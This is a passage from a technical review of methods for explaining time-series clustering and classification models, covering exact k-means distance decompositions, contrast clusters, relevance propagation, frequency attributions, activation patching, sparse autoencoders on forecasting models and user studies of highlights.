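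Even in the chosen graph, representativity and exclusivity measure how strongly a segment is associated with a cluster, not whether the series would change clusters if the segment changed. *k*-means also uses the other nodes and edges, which may be enough to keep the series in the same cluster.

A segment can also characterise a cluster well even if the cluster doesn't match any group that an expert would recognise. Boniol and colleagues compared the clusters with known classes on 113 datasets, using a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. *k*-Graph had the highest average score of the 16 methods, at only 0.275.

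## Testing a highlighted segment against a cluster assignment

Surrogates and attention weights are indirect evidence of why a series belongs to its cluster. *K*-means on raw series allows a direct calculation, because the algorithm assigns a series by comparing squared distances, and each squared distance is a sum over time points.

### Splitting the distance by time point

Ordinary *k*-means puts each series in exactly one cluster, so a change to the series often has no visible effect on the output. A soft assignment gives a graded output instead. If *d*_c = Σₜ (*x*ₜ − *μ*_c,ₜ)² is the squared distance from the series *x* to the cluster's centre, or centroid, *μ*_c, the probability of cluster *c* is

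*P*(*c*) = exp(−*βd*_c) / Σₖ exp(−*βd*ₖ).

The constant *β* sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. When *β* is very large, nearly all the probability goes to the nearest centroid, as in ordinary *k*-means. The log-odds between the series' own cluster and one other cluster are

log [*P*(own) / *P*(other)] = *β* Σₜ [(*x*ₜ − *μ*_other,ₜ)² − (*x*ₜ − *μ*_own,ₜ)²].

The bracket is the exact contribution of time point *t*, up to the common factor *β*. It is positive if the value at *t* is closer to the series' own centroid than to the other centroid.

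In the earlier example of households that use either 1 or 2 kilowatts all week, each of the 168 hours contributes 1 to the total for a 2-kilowatt household, so a correct highlight for *k*-means would colour the whole week evenly.

### The contrast cluster

Suppose a series is (2, 2, 2, 2), its cluster's centroid is the same, and two other clusters have centroids (0, 0, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 0, 0). The contributions depend on which of the two other clusters is the contrast cluster, the alternative against which we explain the assignment.

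| Contrast cluster | Contribution of each time point | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 2, 2) | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 0 | 8 |

Both rows are exact, but they highlight opposite halves of the same series. With 20 clusters, as in two of the datasets that Ozyegen and colleagues used, every series has 19 such highlights, one for each contrast cluster, so a plot can't be interpreted unless it names the contrast cluster.

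A contribution can also differ from the effect of a replacement. Setting the first half of the series to zero changes the total against (0, 0, 2, 2) from 8 to −8, so the series moves to that cluster. The drop of 16 is twice the contribution. The reason becomes clear if we rewrite the bracket as

2(*μ*_own,ₜ − *μ*_other,ₜ)(*x*ₜ − *m*ₜ),

where *m*ₜ is the midpoint between the two centroids at time *t*. The contribution is the drop we would get by replacing the value with this midpoint, which here is 1. So even an exact decomposition has an implicit replacement value. For a given pair of clusters, though, the effect of changing one time point never depends on the others, which removes the disagreements between occlusion and Shapley values described earlier.

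### Other distances and learned encoders

Dynamic time warping can match a time point in one series to a different time point in another. Suppose a spike cluster is centered at (0, 3, 0, 0) and a flat cluster at (0, 0, 0, 0). The series (0, 0, 3, 0) has squared Euclidean distances of 18 and 9 from these centers, so it joins the flat cluster, although it contains the same spike one step later. Warping aligns the two spikes and changes the distances to 0 and 9, so the series joins the spike cluster.

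One can still split these distances by adding up the squared differences along each alignment. Here the whole difference of 9 falls on the spike. But one time point may match several points of a centroid, and the alignment usually differs between centroids. Replacing a segment can also realign the rest of the series, so the segment's contribution no longer predicts the effect of replacing it.

A cluster's centre may also be an actual series, as in *k*-medoids, which Ozyegen and colleagues used for their price data. This method accepts any distance, while they note that *k*-means works only with certain ones.

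With a learned encoder, the distances lie between embeddings. The log-odds are then an exact sum over the entries of the embedding, none of which belongs to a particular time point. To get a highlight, an analyst can treat

*f*(*x*) = *β*(‖*z*(*x*) − *μ*_other‖² − ‖*z*(*x*) − *μ*_own‖²)

as the model's output, where *z*(*x*) is the embedding, and apply any of the attribution methods for classifiers. That brings back their replacement values and other choices. It would at least explain the assignment itself, which DeTSEC's attention weights do not.

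### Rewriting a clustering as a neural network

Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, convert *k*-means into a network so that they can use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards from the output. The conversion requires no retraining and changes no assignment. For a series in cluster *c*, the first layer computes one number for each rival cluster *k*:

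*h*ₖ = *d*ₖ − *d*_c = 2(*μ*_c − *μ*ₖ) · *x* + ‖*μ*ₖ‖² − ‖*μ*_c‖².

This is a linear function of the series, because the squares of *x* cancel. The second layer combines the rivals:

*f*_c = −log Σₖ exp(−*βh*ₖ), for all *k* other than *c*.

The result is the log-odds of cluster *c* against all other clusters combined. It is zero when cluster *c* has a probability of 0.5. It also behaves like a minimum over the other clusters, so the nearest competing cluster largely determines it.

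When *f*_c is propagated back, each rival receives a share in proportion to exp(−*βh*ₖ), so a combined highlight mostly explains why the series was assigned to its cluster rather than to the nearest rival. In the example with four time points and *β* = 0.5, *f*_c is 3.3 and each rival gets half, so the combined highlight covers the whole series. If the second rival is moved further away, from (2, 2, 0, 0) to (2, 2, −1, −1), its *h* rises from 8 to 18 and its share falls below 1%. The second half of the series then almost disappears from the highlight, although it separates the series from that rival more clearly than before.

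The next step divides each rival's share among the time points, using one of several rules. The simplest multiplies each value by its weight and gives the constant term its own score. When (0, 0, 2, 2) is the only rival, this rule assigns 8 to each of the first two time points and −8 to the constant. The exact decomposition assigns 4 to each of those time points, with nothing left over. The simplest rule measures the effect of setting values to zero. Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge that zero may be far from the data, and they use other rules for some inputs.

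They tested the method on images and text. For handwritten digits, they fixed the clusters to the ten digit classes and examined how three versions of *k*-means represented them. The version on raw pixels assigned 63% of the images to the right digit, and the versions with a kernel or a neural network assigned more than 90%. When they separated the scores by rival cluster, the explanation for a "3" against the cluster of fives marked the top of the digit. As in the example above, the explanation depended on the contrast cluster.

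In a deletion test, their method did better than two gradient methods but worse than integrated gradients and a simple local surrogate. The last two both used a reference image at the edge of the cluster, and the test took its replacement values from the same image. As Kauffmann and colleagues point out, this gave those two methods an advantage, so the comparison doesn't show which method is best. The two methods also took much more computation.

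Their text experiment used highlights to judge the clusters themselves. They clustered messages from 20 mailing lists, and the clusters matched the lists poorly, with a purity of 45%. But in two messages from different lists that were assigned to the same cluster, the highlighted words included "evidence" and related words such as "court" and "warrant". They take such cases as support for the clusters. This is a reasonable use of highlights, but it relies on a reader finding the words sensible, and people can read words far more easily than segments of a sensor trace.

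None of these experiments used time series. *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022) applies the same rewriting to stock-market data, but to find important sectors rather than segments. It notes that the method is limited in practice because each rewritten network tests membership in only one cluster, so a full explanation needs as many networks as there are clusters.

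### Attribution without labels

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, explain an encoder without reference to any cluster. Attribution methods need a single number as the output, and an embedding has many entries with no agreed meaning. They therefore keep the embedding of the actual series fixed and use its inner product with the embedding of an altered series:

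*g*(*x*′) = *z*(*x*) · *z*(*x*′).

Integrated gradients or a similar method then scores each time point for its effect on *g*. If the method's scores normally add up to the output minus a baseline, these scores add up to ‖*z*(*x*)‖² minus a baseline. Rotating all the embeddings doesn't change the scores, as it shouldn't, because a rotation preserves all distances.

One of their three test models was a recurrent autoencoder for time series, trained on 2,919 normal heartbeats from ECG5000, a set of 5,000 heartbeats with 140 time points each. They then replaced the highest-scored time points in the abnormal heartbeats with the corresponding points from the average normal heartbeat and measured how far the embedding moved. It moved significantly further than when they replaced random time points, and the version based on integrated gradients did best.

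This is good evidence that the highlights show what affects the embedding, but little evidence that they show what affects the cluster assignment, because an embedding can move a long way without getting closer to another cluster. Suppose segment A determines the first entry of an embedding and segment B the second. A series has the embedding (3, 1), which is also the centroid of its cluster, and the other cluster's centroid is (3, 0). With a linear encoder and a zero baseline, the label-free scores are 9 for A and 1 for B. But both centroids have the same first entry, so the assignment depends only on the second, which A doesn't affect.

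Shifting the embeddings shows the same mismatch. Adding 10 to the first entry of every embedding would leave all distances and clusters unchanged but raise segment A's importance in the label-free highlight. Replacing *g* with the log-odds between two clusters solves both problems and takes about as much programming.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also found that highlights depend heavily on the encoder's training goal. They trained encoders on images of handwritten digits to either reconstruct the images, remove noise, fill in missing parts or classify the digits. The correlations between the encoders' highlights were only 0.31 to 0.44. If this carries over to time series, two deep clustering methods with different training goals could highlight different segments even when they form similar clusters.

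### Right groups for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Researchers use the name for models that give right answers for wrong reasons. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues look for this in models trained without task labels in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). The journal version is titled *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

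In their medical example, the researchers trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 from chest X-ray embeddings produced by an existing model, PubMedCLIP. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 88.6% overall but only 75.2% on the more varied of the two data sources, where it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the COVID-negative images. To find out why, the researchers split the similarity between two embeddings into contributions from pairs of image regions. PubMedCLIP had represented pairs of COVID-19 images as similar largely because both images contained written annotations.

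Their second example, a detector of manufacturing defects, is closer to *k*-means because it scores each product image by its squared distance to nearby training images. The highlights fell mostly on the real defects, but part of each score came from fine-grained noise across the background. Switching to a smoother resizing method removed this noise, and the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the images were better. Blurring the input before calculating distances kept the F1 score at 0.93 after the switch, compared with 0.80 without blurring.

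An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), found such behaviour in at least some cases for every detector it examined. Both studies used images, and neither tested clustering. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues mention anomaly detection in time series as a possible extension.

The same thing can easily happen in *k*-means, because every squared difference counts, whatever its cause. Suppose half of a hospital's heartbeats come from the old recorder, whose click has a height of 2 and lasts 15 time points. Normal and abnormal heartbeats differ by 0.5 over the 50 time points of the QRS complex. The click adds 15 × 4 = 60 to the squared distance between traces from different recorders, while the diagnosis adds only 50 × 0.25 = 12.5. With two clusters, *k*-means would separate the recorders. An exact highlight would mark the click, which would be useful because it would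 show that the clusters reflect the recorder rather than the diagnosis.

### No right answer and no fixed clusters

A classifier's user can compare a highlight with the labelled class. Schlegel and colleagues point out that clusters have no class labels or correct explanations to compare a highlight with. If a highlight marks the recorder click, the user can't tell from the data whether this is an error or a discovery. Planted patterns help only if the algorithm groups the series by them, which the user has to check first.

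The clusters can also change with the random seed, because *k*-means starts from randomly chosen centres. The researcher must also choose the number of clusters, and Ozyegen and colleagues say there is no rule of thumb for this. They plotted the total squared distance to the nearest centre against the number of clusters, looked for the point where the curve flattens, and also tried half and twice that number.

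Changing the number of clusters changes the available contrasts. If the clustering of the four-point series had no cluster at (2, 2, 0, 0), no highlight would mark the second half, even though the series would be the same.

Refitting the clusters after a replacement creates a further problem, because the altered series shifts its own centroid towards itself. Suppose the cluster at (2, 2, 2, 2) has two identical members, and we change the first half of one of them to 0.8. With fixed centroids, its squared distance is 2.88 from its own centroid and 1.28 from (0, 0, 2, 2), so it changes clusters. If we first recalculate its centroid, the centroid moves to (1.4, 1.4, 2, 2), the squared distance falls to 0.72, and the series stays. This effect would be negligible in a cluster of hundreds, but it can matter in very small clusters, which were common in Ozyegen and colleagues' price data. A test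 of what places a series in a cluster has to keep the centroids fixed, because refitting tests how much the series helps to shape the clusters.

### Clustering windows from one long series

*Clustering of Time-Series Subsequences Is Meaningless* (Keogh and Lin, 2005) reports a well-known negative result for a different task: sliding a window along one long series, one time point at a time, and clustering all the segments. Keogh and Lin ran *k*-means repeatedly on windows from one series and on windows from an unrelated series, such as a stock index and a random walk. The cluster centres from two runs on the same series differed about as much as the centres from different series. When they clustered whole series instead, the centres clearly depended on the data.

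Part of the explanation is that the average of all the windows is practically a flat line, because each position in the sliding window passes over almost every time point in the series. This average is also the average of the cluster centres, weighted by cluster size. If there are two clusters of equal size, one centre must therefore be almost exactly the other turned upside down, whatever the data look like.

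Overlapping windows also smear out any pattern. If the series contains a spike one time point wide, the spike appears at a different position in each window that contains it. If a cluster consists of the windows with the spike at positions 1 to 7, its centre has a bump seven time points wide and a seventh of the spike's height, which looks like no segment of the series. *Why Does Subsequence Time-Series Clustering Produce Sine Waves?* (Idé, 2006) showed mathematically why the centres tend towards smooth waves.

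Goldin, Mardales and Nagy replied that the centres do depend on the data (*In Search of Meaning for Time Series Subsequence Clustering*, 2006). They compared sets of centres by the distances between the centres in each set, and could tell which of ten series a set had come from. That refutes the strongest version of the claim. But a set of centres can identify its source series even if none of the centres resembles a pattern in that series, and highlighting a typical segment requires that resemblance. Keogh and Lin themselves suggested clustering only segments that recur in the series, leaving out the near-copies created by overlap.

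This problem does not affect the clustering of whole series, where each series is a single item and there are no shifted copies. Cutting an ECG into separate, aligned heartbeats also avoids it, but sliding a window over the same ECG does not.

### A test for a highlighted segment

Schlegel and colleagues suggest altering a series and recording how its cluster assignment changes, and note that researchers have explored this less than other approaches. A version that accounts for the problems above could work as follows.

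1. Fix the centroids, and the encoder if there is one. Choose a contrast cluster, normally the nearest.
2. Replace the highlighted segment with the same stretch from several members of the contrast cluster. Record the average drop in the log-odds and how often the series changes clusters.
3. Do the same with stretches from the series' own cluster. If the log-odds drop about as much, the cause may be the jumps at the segment's edges.
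4. Replace random segments of equal length, say 99 of them, with stretches from the contrast cluster, and compare the drops.
5. Refit the clustering with new seeds, with random subsets of the series, and with more and fewer clusters. Match the new clusters to the old ones by their members and repeat the comparison.

If the highlighted segment beats nearly all the random ones in 19 of 20 refits, we can reasonably say that it helps place the series in that group. If the series keeps being grouped with different series from one refit to the next, it has no stable assignment to explain, and the result for any single clustering means little.

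For Euclidean *k*-means, highlights from the exact decomposition will usually do well in the first four steps, because the test nearly repeats their calculation. The test is more useful for highlights from attention weights or surrogates. In the household example, the surrogate decision tree highlights Tuesday at 7 p.m. Replacing the 2 kilowatts at that hour with 1 lowers the difference in squared distances from 168 to 166, but replacing any other hour has the same effect, so the highlighted hour is no better than a random one. *K*-means would move the household to the other cluster only after 85 of the 168 hours had changed.

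## What a segment's location leaves out: shape, frequency, combination and internal steps

Deleting a highlighted segment can change the model's output more than deleting any of the random segments it is compared with. This result shows where a change to the series affects the output, but not which property of the segment the model uses, how the segment combines with others, or what the model computes from it.

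### Which property of the segment matters

The heart-rate record used earlier rises from 96 to 104 between minutes 16 and 24. Three models could depend on these nine readings in different ways. One could use their average, another the rise from the first reading to the last, and a third their spread (the standard deviation). Replacing the segment with zeros changes all three quantities, so a deletion test highlights the same segment for each model. More selective edits can distinguish the models.

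| Edit to the segment | Average | Rise | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Subtract 20 from every reading | 80 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Reverse the order | 100 | −8 | 2.6 |
| Shuffle the readings | 100 | Varies, 0 on average | 2.6 |
| Replace every reading with the average | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Move the segment to another time | 100 | 8 | 2.6 |

If only the level shift changes the output, the model probably uses the average. Flattening the segment removes both the rise and the spread, so it can't separate them, but reversing the segment can. To test for shape, the analyst could keep the first and last readings and turn the steady rise into a sudden step. That raises the spread to 3.8, so a model that uses the spread would also respond. The analyst would need the result of another edit to rule that out.

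Moving a segment can change both its position in the window and its distance from neighboring segments. If an analyst moves only the QRS complex of a heartbeat, its distances from the P wave and the T wave change. Moving the whole heartbeat preserves these distances. If a model's output changes only after the first edit, the model relies on the intervals between waves, not on where the heartbeat lies in the window.

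Each edit also has side effects. Subtracting 20 creates a drop of 19 at the start of the segment and a jump of 21 at the end. Shuffling raises the average step between neighbouring readings from 1 to about 3.3, so a model might respond to the new jaggedness rather than the loss of the rise. Making the same edit to a segment outside the highlight gives some idea of how much these side effects contribute.

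*Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for this kind of experiment. A user looks at the attribution scores, edits the series by hand and sees how the prediction changes. The tool also places the edited series on a two-dimensional map of the whole dataset to show which class it has moved towards. This is useful for finding hypotheses, but a person who tries many edits will eventually find one that changes the prediction, so the hypothesis needs testing on other series.

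### Rhythms without a location

Some properties of a time series don't belong to any one segment. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that classifies a pure wave by its frequency. No particular peak or trough matters, so a highlight over time will either cover the whole series or pick out a few peaks arbitrarily.

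Vielhaben and colleagues score frequencies using the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies. They place two fixed layers in front of the trained model. The first turns the series into waves and the second turns the waves back into the original series, so the model receives the same input as before and needs no retraining. An attribution method can then assign scores to the waves between the two layers. They call this setup a virtual inspection layer.

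The calculation starts from ordinary scores *R*ₙ for the time points. If *c*ₖ(*n*) is the value of wave *k* at time *n*, the waves add up to the series: *x*ₙ = Σₖ *c*ₖ(*n*). Each wave then receives a share of every time point's score in proportion to its share of the value:

*R*ₖ = Σₙ [*c*ₖ(*n*) / *x*ₙ] *R*ₙ.

The scores of the waves add up to the same total as the scores of the time points. For example, a model might compute *x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₄ on the series (3, 1, 3, 1), which is the sum of a constant level of 2 and a fast wave (1, −1, 1, −1).

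| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the time point | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Share of the constant level | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Share of the fast wave | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The model responds only to the alternation, so adding 10 to every reading would leave the output at 4. The scores for the waves make this clear, but the scores over time suggest that high readings support the output and low readings count against it.

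Vielhaben and colleagues applied the method to a network that classifies the speaker's sex from raw recordings of spoken digits with 92% accuracy. Over time, relevance was spread fairly evenly across the loud part of the recording. Over frequencies, it was concentrated between 180 and 200 hertz and at multiples of that range, which is typical of female voices. The frequency scores are far more informative, but they contain any errors in the original scores because the method only redistributes those scores. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore extended the deletion test so that it can remove frequencies as well as time points.

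A frequency highlight has the opposite weakness to a time highlight. A click one time point long contains every frequency in equal strength, so the recorder click from the earlier example would spread across the whole frequency axis. A compromise is to cut the series into short windows and transform each one separately, which gives a score for each frequency in each window. At the recordings' 8,000 samples a second, a window of 256 samples lasts 0.03 seconds and separates frequencies about 31 hertz apart, which is too coarse to tell 180 from 200 hertz. A window of 2,048 samples separates frequencies about 4 hertz apart but lasts about a quarter of a second.

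*Time series saliency maps* (2025) calculates integrated gradients over frequencies and shows that, for the Fourier transform, this is equivalent to the virtual inspection layer. Frehr and colleagues describe FreqRISE, which applies RISE's random masking to frequencies but needs many runs and often gives noisy maps. FLEXtime instead learns a mask over frequency bands. It is designed for signals whose frequency content stays constant, so its mask doesn't show when a band matters.

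### Either segment or both

As the example of two abnormal beats showed, two segments can have equal Shapley values whether the model needs both or either one is enough. The table compares these two rules with a third, in which each segment adds half of the full output. Under all three rules, the output is 0 if both segments, A and B, are missing.

| Segments present | Either is enough | Both are needed | Each adds half |
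|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of each segment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop after deleting one segment | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A plot of the Shapley values would colour both segments equally for all three rules, but the rules differ in practice. If a loose sensor erases segment A, an alarm that follows the first rule still works, while one that follows the second never sounds.

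The last row of the table is the output with both segments, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. It is negative when the segments can replace each other and positive when they only work together. A heartbeat cut into 18 patches has 153 pairs, so measuring every interaction by deletion takes 172 runs of the model, one on the intact series, 18 with a single patch deleted and 153 with a pair deleted. That is practical for one heartbeat, but not for every pair of 360 time points in a large dataset.

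Deleting segments in pairs can miss repeated evidence. If a series contains three abnormal beats and any one of them is enough for the model's prediction, deleting any two changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction measured from the intact series is zero. Starting from a series with no abnormal beats and restoring them gives an interaction of −1 for every pair. An analyst who suspects that a series contains many copies of the same evidence should therefore restore segments as well as delete them.

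Measuring interactions between segments also doesn't show whether their order matters. A model might require a fall in blood pressure followed by a rise in heart rate, and swapping the two segments would test this. Even a complete set of such experiments shows only how the output responds to the input. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* points out that an explanation can pass output-based tests and still misrepresent the model's internal reasoning.

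### Copying internal values between runs

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes input attribution from mechanistic interpretability, which analyses a model's internal representations and mechanisms to try to explain how it turns inputs into outputs. One of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as replacing some of a model's internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input, then observing the effect on the output.

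With the heartbeat classifier, an analyst could run the intact trace, which gives a probability of 0.96, and save the output of one attention head. Flattening the recorder click lowers the probability to 0.08. The analyst then runs the flattened trace again, replacing that head's output with the saved values. If the probability rises to 0.74, the head has restored (0.74 − 0.08) / (0.96 − 0.08) = 75% of the difference. The head evidently carries information about the click that later layers use. Repeating the experiment on other heads and layers shows where that information travels in the model, which highlights on the input cannot reveal.

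Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, used activation patching on a transformer with three layers of eight attention heads. The model identifies which of nine speakers pronounced a Japanese vowel from 25 time points with 12 values each, and is right for 97.6% of the test recordings. They chose a recording that the model classified correctly with near certainty and another by the same speaker that it misclassified. They copied activations from the model's run on the first recording into its run on the second and measured how much the probability of the correct speaker rose. They repeated the experiment with another pair.

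| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right speaker before copying | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Gain from copying all heads of the first layer | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Gain from the best single head | 0.68 (head 6) | 0.19 (head 3) |
| Most influential positions within that head | 1, 16, 21, 23 | 0, 3, 17, 23 |

In both pairs, the first layer had the largest effect. In the first pair, copying it restored nearly the whole prediction. But the best head and most of the best positions differed between pairs, so a diagram of one pair may not describe how the model usually identifies a speaker.

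The gains also show how the heads combine. In the first pair, each of five first-layer heads alone raised the probability to more than 0.78. Their separate gains add up to well over 3, but the probability could rise by only 0.89, so these heads can largely replace one another. In the second pair, no single head came close to the effect of the whole layer, which suggests that the model needed several heads together.

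Within head 6, the gains from copying one position at a time added up to only 0.43, compared with 0.68 for the whole head. Combining the five most influential positions from all heads and layers raised the probability to 0.54, but adding a sixth lowered it to 0.48, and combining ten raised it to 0.74. Kalnāre and colleagues attribute this to interference between components, which means that adding up the separate effects won't reconstruct the circuit.

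The researchers draw their results as a graph with arrows from input time points to heads and from heads to the predicted class. The experiment doesn't fully support the first set of arrows, because the copied value at position 21 is the head's output there, which is a weighted average over all 25 positions. Even the vectors that enter the first layer have passed through three convolutions, so each can depend on nine time points. The experiment therefore locates influential values inside the model but doesn't show which time points in the recording are influential. The researchers also padded shorter recordings with zeros at the end, so some of the effect at late positions could come from a difference in length.

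The direction of copying affects which heads an experiment finds. Suppose either of two heads is enough for a prediction. Copying one head's values from the correct run into the wrong run restores the prediction, but copying one head's values from the wrong run into the correct run does no damage, because the other head is still intact. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) pairs the "either" case with copying from the wrong run into the correct one, but in this example that experiment would miss both heads. Kalnāre and colleagues copied from the correct run into the wrong one, so they found values that are enough to restore a prediction but may have missed some that are necessary for it.

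*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, gives further reasons for caution. The copied value may not fit the rest of the run, several redundant circuits may exist, or the behaviour may depend on a pattern spread over many values. The book recommends using pairs of inputs that differ in a controlled way, and running control experiments that copy unrelated values. Flattening one click produces such a pair, whereas two recordings of the same speaker differ in many ways. For the speaker model, a useful control would be to copy from a third person's recording. If the prediction moved to that person just as readily, the patch would be transferring a speaker's whole identity and would reveal little about why the model made the original mistake.

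### Inside forecasting models trained on many datasets

Time-series foundation models are large networks trained on many different datasets so that they can forecast new series without further training. Researchers have begun to examine their hidden vectors with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from those vectors. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) probes for seven properties. Trends and shifts in level were easy to read from early layers, while deeper layers specialised in the spread of values and in change points. Frequencies and stretches in time were the hardest to read with a linear probe. *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses artificial windows of 128 time points, each with a shift in the mean, a change in variance or a trend, which makes these properties easier to tell apart.

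A successful probe shows that the hidden vectors contain information about a property, not that the forecast depends on it. Interventions on the hidden values come closer to showing dependence. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) subtracts the median hidden values for constant series from those for wavy series, then adds a multiple of the difference to the hidden values of another series to steer its forecast towards a wave. *time2time* (2025) replaces the mean and standard deviation of each hidden value over time with those from another series, such as one that contains a rare event. Both interventions act on a general property of the series and need no highlighted location. But even if adding the difference makes a forecast wavy, the model may use a different direction in its hidden values when it forecasts a wavy series without intervention.

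Munasinghe and Wickramanayake, in *Unveiling Signal Property Usage in Transformers for Time Series Classification*, test whether transformer classifiers use signal properties such as frequency, amplitude and trend. They train a decoder to rebuild the series from the classifier's hidden vectors, mask one attention head at a time, and measure how much of each property disappears from the rebuilt series. They count a loss of more than 20% as evidence that the head extracts that property. On three datasets, a plain transformer showed hardly any losses and a specialised one, GTN, showed the largest. They conclude that the plain transformer makes little use of these properties, but it could equally have several heads that carry the same property, so that masking one loses nothing. The test also measures what the decoder can rebuild from the hidden vectors, which the classifier might not use.

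Sparse autoencoders let researchers search for properties without choosing them in advance. These networks are trained to rewrite each hidden vector as a sum of a few items from a long list of learned directions, called features. Kalnāre and colleagues found a feature whose strongest responses all came from one speaker's recordings, around time point 22, where three of the twelve channels peaked and another dipped. This describes the input more specifically than a highlighted segment does, but the researchers had not yet tested whether changing the feature changes the prediction.

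*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) ran such tests on Chronos-T5-Large, a forecasting model with 710 million parameters. The autoencoders have 8,192 features per layer, of which 64 are active at a time. Mishra removed features one at a time and then cumulatively, and measured the forecast error.

| Encoder block | Features tested | Median rise in error, one removed | Largest rise | Error at start and end of cumulative removal |
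|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |
| 23, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 to 3.58 |

All 392 single removals made the forecasts worse, and Mishra concludes that every tested feature matters. The last row makes this doubtful. Removing any one of 200 features raised the error by almost the same amount (standard deviation 0.03), yet removing them cumulatively left the error unchanged. A likely explanation is that passing the hidden vectors through the autoencoder adds an error of about 2.4, whichever feature is removed. Comparing each removal with the autoencoder's full reconstruction, instead of the unmodified model, would show whether this is right.

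The very large effects in block 11 are harder to explain this way, so some features there probably matter. Mishra labelled 1,024 features in that block as responding to upward shifts in level, and concludes that Chronos depends on detecting abrupt changes. But the labels come from correlations on artificial series, and 82.8% of all features have no label. The number of features with this label also doesn't show that removing those features causes the large effects. The removal tests used only one family of datasets and, except in the larger run, only four forecast samples per window.

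*Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) reports quite different results for a small forecasting transformer, a one-layer version of PatchTST trained on eight standard benchmarks. Yıldırım applied sparse autoencoders to the model's feed-forward network. Making the autoencoders' list of features eight times longer changed the forecast error by only 0.214% on average. Amplifying the most active features fivefold moved the forecasts by 0.031 on average, about 3% of a standard deviation of the data. Yıldırım takes this as evidence that the model doesn't need to pack many features into few dimensions, which would help explain why simple linear models forecast these benchmarks so well. The small effects could also mean that the features describe the model's workings poorly, and Yıldırım acknowledges that a different decomposition might find stronger structure.

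Yıldırım also cites work by Heap and colleagues, who extracted seemingly interpretable features from transformers with random, untrained weights. A feature that responds to rising segments may therefore reflect the data rather than anything the model has learned. The randomisation test detects the same problem in highlights. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) found no earlier use of sparse autoencoders on clinical time-series models that accounts for how the data are arranged over time and across variables.

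### What readers take from a highlight

Few studies have tested how people interpret highlights on time series, and most measure something other than correct understanding. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), participants reported whether an explanation helped them understand a prediction, which shows only whether they felt they understood. They answered yes in 86 of 200 cases with highlights from LIME, 82 of 200 with highlights from SHAP and 7 of 200 with no explanation. The reported averages imply 20 participants per condition, with ten predictions each.

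*CGS-Mask* (2023) describes a larger pilot study with 254 participants aged 5 to 83. More than 65% ranked its simplified masks first among six methods. In a reading task with four variables and ten time steps, participants judged the variables' importance correctly 85.4% of the time with these masks and 40.6% with numerical ones, and took about 6 seconds instead of 19. This is good evidence that the masks are easier to read, but a mask that misrepresented the model could be just as easy to read.

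Eini Porat and colleagues tested participants' understanding with an objective task and also asked about trust and satisfaction. Their explanations are summaries made of example series rather than highlights, and graduate students benefited more from them than other participants did. Examples may suit time series better than highlights in general. Vielhaben and colleagues cite a comparison in which users preferred seeing the most similar training series over seeing relevance scores overlaid on a series.

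Even experts may misinterpret explanations. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022) notes that users may trust a system more when it attends to familiar parts of a signal, and that domain experts may struggle with less intuitive series. Hahn and colleagues cite a warning by Doshi-Velez and Kim that user studies tend to favour explanations that look right at first, whether or not they are correct.

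There is little direct evidence on whether people infer more from a highlight than it supports, but the two-segment example would make a simple test. Researchers could show participants a series with two equally coloured segments, explain how Shapley values work, and ask what would happen to the prediction if one segment were missing. The choices would be "no change", "a partial drop", "a complete drop" and "impossible to tell from this plot". Only the last is right, so the share of participants who chose another answer would measure how often readers wrongly think the highlights show how the model combines the segments.
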